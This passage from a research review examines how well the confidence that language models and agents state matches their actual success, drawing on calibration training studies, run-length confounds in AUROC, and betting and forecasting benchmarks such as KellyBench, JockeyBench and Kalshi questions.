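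Evidence from larger models is hard to use. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) reports that web search made four models overconfident, including GPT-5, whose ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17. But GPT-5 got 91% of the questions right with search, so its ECE would have been only 0.09 even if it had been completely certain of every answer. If the published ECE is right, much of the error must be underconfidence.

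Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state better confidence. RLCR, the reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. This is the danger described earlier for mathematics, where RLCR's bonus for a right answer was only just large enough. Their alternative gives these rewards for a stated confidence p:

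Right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − p)²]

Wrong answer: −β₂p²

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5% and ECE was 0.30. When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the formula simplifies to (1 + β)c − β(p − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is RLCR with a bigger bonus for being right, so the result mostly shows that the size of the bonus matters.

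### Confidence from the whole record

A developer who can see token probabilities can use them to estimate an agent's chance of success, without relying on the confidence it states. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from the token probabilities of a completed run, such as how uncertain the first and last steps were, how much confidence varied within a step, and how it changed from one step to the next. They then used runs marked as successes or failures to train a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability of success. The version in the table keeps only the most useful features.

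| Question set | Stated confidence: ECE | AUROC | Features of the run: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the features improved both calibration and discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell sharply but AUROC improved little, so the gain came largely from shifting confidence towards the low success rate. Temperature scaling of the last step's token probability left an ECE of 0.436 on the exam, probably because it can lower high confidence only towards 50%, while a logistic regression can lower it to the base rate. Platt scaling of a single signal would have been a fairer comparison.

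Moving a predictor to new tasks also affects its calibration and its ranking of runs differently. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was 0.645, the same as for a predictor fitted to the exam itself, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. It ranked the runs equally well, but the success rate it had learned from MMLU-Pro did not apply to the exam. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, a predictor fitted to seven other task sets had a better ECE than one fitted directly to GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

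No single feature was best on every question set. The strongest feature on a set usually described the first or last step, though among the features the method kept, those describing changes between steps were the most common. The method requires a completed run, so it can help decide whether to accept a result but not whether to stop early.

### When a good score measures the length of the run

Failing agents often keep trying until they run out of steps, which can make a worthless confidence score look good. Suppose successful runs take 10 steps and failing runs take 50. A score that falls with every step, whatever the agent does, will rank a random step from a successful run above a random step from a failing run 90% of the time. Four fifths of the failing steps come after step 10, so they score lower than every successful step. Comparisons with the other fifth come out even on average,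 which adds the remaining 10 percentage points.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) scored runs by multiplying the confidences stated at each step, so the score shrinks as steps accumulate. With GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, this score had an AUROC of 0.909. Replacing every stated confidence with a random number gave 0.916, and using only the number of steps gave 0.957. The paper's formula also takes a root that would remove most of the effect of length, but the random scores' high AUROC and ECE fit a plain product. The confound with run length was weaker on a shopping task and almost absent on a set of simulated websites.

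A step in a successful run might have higher confidence than a step in a failing one because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these three reasons. The usual pooled AUROC mixes them because it compares steps from all tasks and all stages. An AUROC that compares only the average confidence on each task isolates difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes the effect of length.

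For an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld, stated confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.740, lower than the 0.817 for a score based only on the step number. Over the first three steps, where the length of the attempt can't help, the step number fell to chance, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.689. Most of this signal came from recognising easy tasks, since the AUROC was 0.825 between tasks but 0.606 between attempts at the same task.

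### Training an agent on the outcome

Hathidara then trained the agent to predict how its own runs would end. In each round it made six attempts at each of four tasks. It earned a reward for succeeding and, at every step t, a further reward of

1 − (cₜ − Y)²

where cₜ is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Four versions of this reward added small bonuses to stop the confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1.

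ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. Failing runs are longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence moved toward that rate, falling from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05, which is what a constant forecast of the base rate would score.

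One of the bonuses also encouraged some overconfidence. It rewarded confidence near 50%, so for a true probability p, the total reward is highest at a stated confidence of (2p + 0.4)/2.8, which is 18% when p is 5%. Stated confidence averaged 16% across the two versions with this bonus and about 8% in each of the two that instead rewarded variation around the average.

The agent learned something beyond the base rate. The AUROC pooled over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the version, while a control version that rewarded only the correct format gained just 0.02. The AUROC of the first estimate, which the agent gave before seeing the result of any action, also rose, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

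The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. Its AUROC for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task showed no reliable change, though that comparison rests on only 7 to 13 tasks per version. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get better at telling these attempts apart in the first few steps, but the control was not enough to show that the calibration reward caused the improvement.

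Training had mixed practical benefits on ALFWorld. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training. But if the agent attempted only the half of the tasks where its early confidence was highest, it would succeed on 35% to 36% of them, no more than before training.

What a user should do about low confidence also depends on whether the problem is the task or the attempt. If the task is too hard for the agent, starting again will probably waste another run, and the task should go to a person or a stronger model. If only this attempt has gone wrong, a fresh one is worthwhile. Low confidence from Hathidara's trained agent is better evidence that the task is too hard than that the attempt has gone wrong.

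## Forecasts and bets: overconfidence measured in money

Overconfidence can lose a bettor money by making a bad bet look good or by leading the bettor to stake too much on a good one.

### Kelly betting

Kelly betting stakes the share of wealth that maximises long-run growth. It is named after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. If a winning bet earns r dollars of profit per dollar staked, and its chance of winning is p, the share to stake is

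f = [rp − (1 − p)] / r

A negative result means the bettor should not bet. At even money r is 1, so the formula reduces to f = 2p − 1.

Suppose each bet in a series pays even money and has a 55% chance of winning. A bettor who knows this stakes 10% of their wealth each time, while one who believes the chance is 70% stakes 40%. For a bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth, the expected log growth per bet is 0.55 × ln(1 + f) + 0.45 × ln(1 − f). The last column shows what happens to $100 after 55 wins and 45 losses.

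| Believed chance | Stake | Log growth per bet | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (correct) | 10% | +0.005 | $165 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.000 | $99 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.045 | $1 |

Each of these bets earns an average of 10 cents per dollar staked. The size of the stakes alone ruins the bettor who believes the chance of winning is 70%. When the bettor stakes 40% of their wealth each time, one win and one loss multiply it by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and 55 wins in 100 are too few to make up for that. Overconfidence of five percentage points is enough to remove all the growth.

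The difference between the top and bottom rows, 0.050, is also the overconfident bettor's excess log loss. A Kelly bettor at even money multiplies their wealth by 2p after a win and by 2(1 − p) after a loss, so

Log growth = ln 2 − log loss

If the true chance of winning is 55%, the expected log loss is 0.688 for a bettor who believes 55% and 0.738 for one who believes 70%. Even odds imply a 50% chance, which has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, so only the bettor who believes 55% forecasts better than the odds. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, at fair odds, a Kelly bettor's wealth grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

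Professional gamblers often stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount to protect themselves against errors in their estimates. With a quarter of the 40% Kelly stake, the bettor who believed 70% would have bet the correct 10%.

### A football season

Grady and colleagues had five models bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each model played the season five times, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000 in the results. It received past results, player statistics and odds, and wrote its own forecasting software. On each of 120 matchdays, it saw the fixtures and odds, placed at least one bet of a penny or more, and then received the results. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so random betting would lose about 5% of the money staked.

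| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The last column compares the forecasts with the odds on the bets each model placed, so it doesn't depend on stake size. All five models forecast worse than the market, and Grady and colleagues consider this the main cause of the losses.

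The money lost to bad forecasts depended on stake size. With full Kelly stakes at fair odds, a disadvantage of 0.016 per bet over GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets would have cost it about 84% of its bankroll. It lost only 8%, partly because it staked only a few per cent of its bankroll at a time. In one run it found that its software could not beat the odds, and it bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays.

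Some of the bad forecasts were clearly overconfident. For the opening match, Claude's software gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City, while the odds implied 12.5%. A full Kelly stake would have been 32% of the bankroll. Claude staked a quarter of that, and Burnley lost. In one run, GLM-5 noticed that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning were winning about 30% of the time, but it never corrected the software.

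Grady and colleagues counted how many of the 25 runs had each kind of failure:

| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Miscalibrated probabilities for draws or outsiders | 22 |
| No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Betting tools called incorrectly | 13 |
| No principled rule for stake size | 9 |
| Season declared over too early | 8 |
| Forecasting software never updated | 7 |
| Kelly formula written but never used | 7 |

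Miscalibration was therefore nearly universal, but the study can't show what share of the losses it caused. Higher log loss can also come from weak discrimination, and most runs had several failures at once. Some losses had nothing to do with confidence, such as when Kimi K2.5 once staked 98% of its bankroll through a faulty command.

The instructions may also have increased the losses from overconfidence. The season ended before the models' training cutoff, so they might have remembered the results. To stop them using this knowledge, Grady and colleagues threatened to ban any model that didn't follow a rules-based strategy. Claude sometimes recognised that the advantage its software calculated for a bet on a promoted team was implausible, but followed the software anyway. A bettor free to use its own judgement might have skipped those bets.

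The task was hard for people too. A person with two years' experience modelling football earned 5.1%, but on only 39 bets, which by that person's own probabilities had a 38% chance of losing money overall. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%.

### How choosing bets selects errors

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JockeyBench*, tested 29 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 324 Japanese horse races. The models never saw the odds. In the main test each model wrote a program that gave every horse a probability of winning, and could revise it after each of ten race days. Xie and colleagues then worked out what the forecasts would have earned. They backed a model's top pick whenever

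q × O > 1

where q is the model's probability and O is the total payout per yen staked. The stake followed the Kelly formula but could not exceed 1% of the bankroll, a limit that applied to 96% of the bets.

Every model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 3.2% of the bankroll for GPT-6 Astra to 67.5% for a small Qwen model. Only 13 of 145 runs made a profit. Although 25 of the 29 models beat a random guess, that was far from enough to make a profit because the racing authority keeps about 20% of all stakes.

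Xie and colleagues also tried having nine of the models estimate each race's probabilities directly instead of through a program. Seven of the nine were underconfident about their top picks, which won more often than predicted. But all nine were overconfident about the picks that the betting rule selected, with both methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its top picks an average chance of 17.9%, and 22.1% of them won. It gave its selected bets an average chance of 17.5%, and only 7.2% won. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its 422 selected bets an average chance of 16.8%, which implies about 71 winners, but only 22 (5.2%) won.

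This reversal can happen even to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives two horses a 20% chance each. Their true chances are 30% and 10%, so the model is right on average. Market odds that reflect the true chances pay 3.33 and 10 times the stake. For the stronger horse, q × O is 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.67, which doesn't qualify for a bet under the rule. For the weaker horse, it is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which does. The selected bets therefore win 10% of the time, half as often as the model predicted.

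The rule selects bets where the model's estimate differs from the market's, and the gap is largest where the model lacks information that other bettors have or where its estimate happens to be too high. Xie and colleagues connect this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one whose value has been overestimated. In a betting market, a high payout is evidence that the horse will probably lose. The coding contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because every contract paid one dollar and its price carried no information about its difficulty.

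Smaller stakes reduce the losses from such bets but don't make them profitable. When Xie and colleagues staked the same amount on each selection that GLM-5.3-Flash forecast directly, the bets lost 55% of the money staked, almost the same as the 56% lost with varying stakes.

A better remedy is to show the models the odds. When five models repeated the task with the odds visible, their forecasts became almost identical to the market's. Without the odds, the models found at least one horse that seemed worth backing in nearly every race, and betting on all such horses lost 40% to 48% of the money staked. With the odds, most of these apparent bargains disappeared, and three of the five models found none in any race. Betting on their top picks anyway still lost 22% to 25%.

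Correcting overconfidence improved the forecasts, but they still scored far worse than the market odds. In one run, Kimi-K3's program gave its top picks an average chance of 53.9%. Raising the temperature reduced this to 29.3% without changing any of the picks. The program's advantage in log loss over a uniform guess rose from 0.093 to 0.383, compared with 0.757 for the market odds.

### Questions from prediction markets

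In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) had five models answer 300 yes-or-no questions from the American exchange Kalshi, without placing bets. The questions all closed after October 1, 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Published ECE | Brier skill score |
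|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +5 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9 | 0.284 | −0.407 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12 | 0.298 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +15 | 0.395 | −0.799 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16 | 0.297 | −0.437 |

All five models were overconfident, and only Claude did better than a constant forecast of the base rate. Nel also concludes that extra reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 reasoned the longest and had the highest ECE.

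The published ECEs are probably too high, because the calculation treats a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". The prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, the share of events that happened. Its accuracy was 65%, so it must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer.

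The skill scores have the same problem. A model that stated 80% confidence in every answer and got 65% right would have a skill score of about −0.04, far above the −0.799 published for GPT-5.2. The gaps in the table avoid this problem because they compare accuracy with confidence in the chosen answer. They still show that every model is overconfident, but by 5 to 16 points instead of 12 to 40.

Newer forecasting agents are better calibrated. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance on so few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate but had an ECE of 0.110. Searching lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models.

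On 54 of the questions, the agents' forecasts could be compared with prices from another exchange, Polymarket, which the agents were not allowed to see. Six agents scored within three points of the market on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. That is a strong result for a forecaster, but to make a profit, a bettor has to beat the price by enough to cover trading costs.

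### Why good calibration doesn't guarantee a profit

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, separate the profit from a bet into parts. Suppose a contract costs q, the event's true probability is p*, and a forecaster believes p. If the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event when that number is negative, then before trading costs

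Expected profit = 2(p − q)(p* − q) = [(p* − q)² − (p* − p)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement between the forecaster and the market, which is never negative.

For the weaker horse in the earlier example, the model forecasts a 20% chance, while the price and the true chance are both 10%. Its disadvantage in accuracy and the disagreement term are both 0.01, so the expected profit is zero, and any trading cost turns it into a loss. With Kelly stakes the model would do worse, losing about 3.6% of its wealth per bet in the long run even without costs. Yet its 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated across the two horses. Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes over all forecasts, while profit depends on the price and size of each bet.

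An overconfident forecaster can also make money. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the forecaster puts the probability of an event at 90%, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market, but the event is still underpriced, so each contract earns 10 cents on average. In the formula, the disagreement term of 0.16 is larger than the accuracy disadvantage of 0.08. A forecaster who used Kelly stakes, however, would put 80% of their wealth on each bet and would tend to lose money over repeated bets, with expected log growth of −0.29 per bet.

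Gu and colleagues tested several staking rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, assuming that the bets didn't move prices. When stakes were proportional to the model's disagreement with the market, the best version of Gemini 3.1 Pro made a profit of 39% of the money staked, Claude Fable 5 made 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol made 27%. All three were more accurate than the market. One version of GPT-5.5 made 17% even though it was apparently less accurate than the market, because its disagreements were large and often in the right direction. Most of the 18 models lost money.

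The published comparisons imply that full Kelly betting lost nearly everything with four of five leading forecasters. With GPT-5.6 Sol it made more than ten times the money staked, but the uncertainty ranged from near-total loss to extremely large gains. Gu and colleagues attribute these results to the rule's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities.

They also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days, using stakes based on the Brier score, and it finished with $360.67. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. A month of trading by one agent can show that the method works with real orders and fees, but not that it has a lasting advantage. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

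### Forecasters that are too cautious

Forecasting agents are sometimes underconfident. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an audit in which experts examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary, multiplied this by 1.22, the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave turnout above 1.3 million a 25% chance, but more than two million people voted.

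The agent also gave a United Nations ceasefire resolution an 8% chance of passing. It had described how the resolution could pass, and the resolution passed that way. In both cases, the agent's final probability was lower than its reasoning suggested.

An 8% forecast can be called underconfident about the event, but it is also a confident "no", and anyone betting on it would have lost. These examples fit a habit of underestimating the chance of unusual events better than a general reluctance to be sure. The sample can't show how common the habit is, since a forecaster's worst misses are bound to include low probabilities for events that happened. The agent also made the opposite error in the audit, giving an 85% chance to a large fall in the Argentine peso that didn't happen.

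*rTaste* (2026) gives more systematic evidence from agents that designed experiments and forecast whether results they had specified in advance would occur. On average, the probabilities given by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low, while those given by Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, were too high.

For a Kelly bettor, underconfidence is the safer error. In the reverse of the earlier example, the true chance of winning an even-money bet is 70% and the bettor believes it is 55%. The bettor stakes 10% of their wealth instead of 40%, and log growth is +0.035 instead of +0.082. The excess log loss, 0.047, is almost as large as the overconfident bettor's 0.050, but this bettor's wealth still grows because a belief of 55% is closer to the truth than the 50% implied by the odds.

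### Chess with a hidden king

The bets so far had known prices, but in many sequences of decisions a model acts on a belief about something hidden without being quoted any odds. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, studied this with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer that status to another piece, then do so again 15 moves after each transfer. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. Its opponent was a simple program, and the game recorded which piece was actually the Regent.

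Joshi looked at captures of pieces that the model had given more than a 50% chance of being the Regent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only model given the full set of tests, was right in 1 of 62 such captures over 80 games. Its Brier score over all captures was 0.1445 (lower is better), compared with 0.0203 for assigning every enemy piece the same probability. Nearly all of the difference came from the high-confidence captures.

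Locating the Regent may have been too hard. Once the Regent could move, none of the predictors Joshi tried did reliably better than giving every piece the same probability, even one with access to the game's internal state. The high confidence was still unjustified, because a player who can't tell the pieces apart should give each of them a low probability. The result may partly reflect the choice of model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which another benchmark had ranked the worst calibrated of 15 models.

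The other models did better, in much smaller samples:

| Model | Right | High-confidence captures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 (2%) | 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 (14%) | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 (29%) | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer replies allowed | 4 (40%) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 (50%) | 8 |

A calibrated model would be right in more than half of these captures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but chance could explain the differences among the other four rows.

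Winning a game was weak evidence of the quality of these beliefs. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20% and gave a third square none. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece happened to be the Regent. More generally, when the model had named at least two suspects, 74% of its captures were of pieces it had not named. Its stated beliefs seem to have had little influence on its moves, so correcting the probabilities alone might not have changed how it played.
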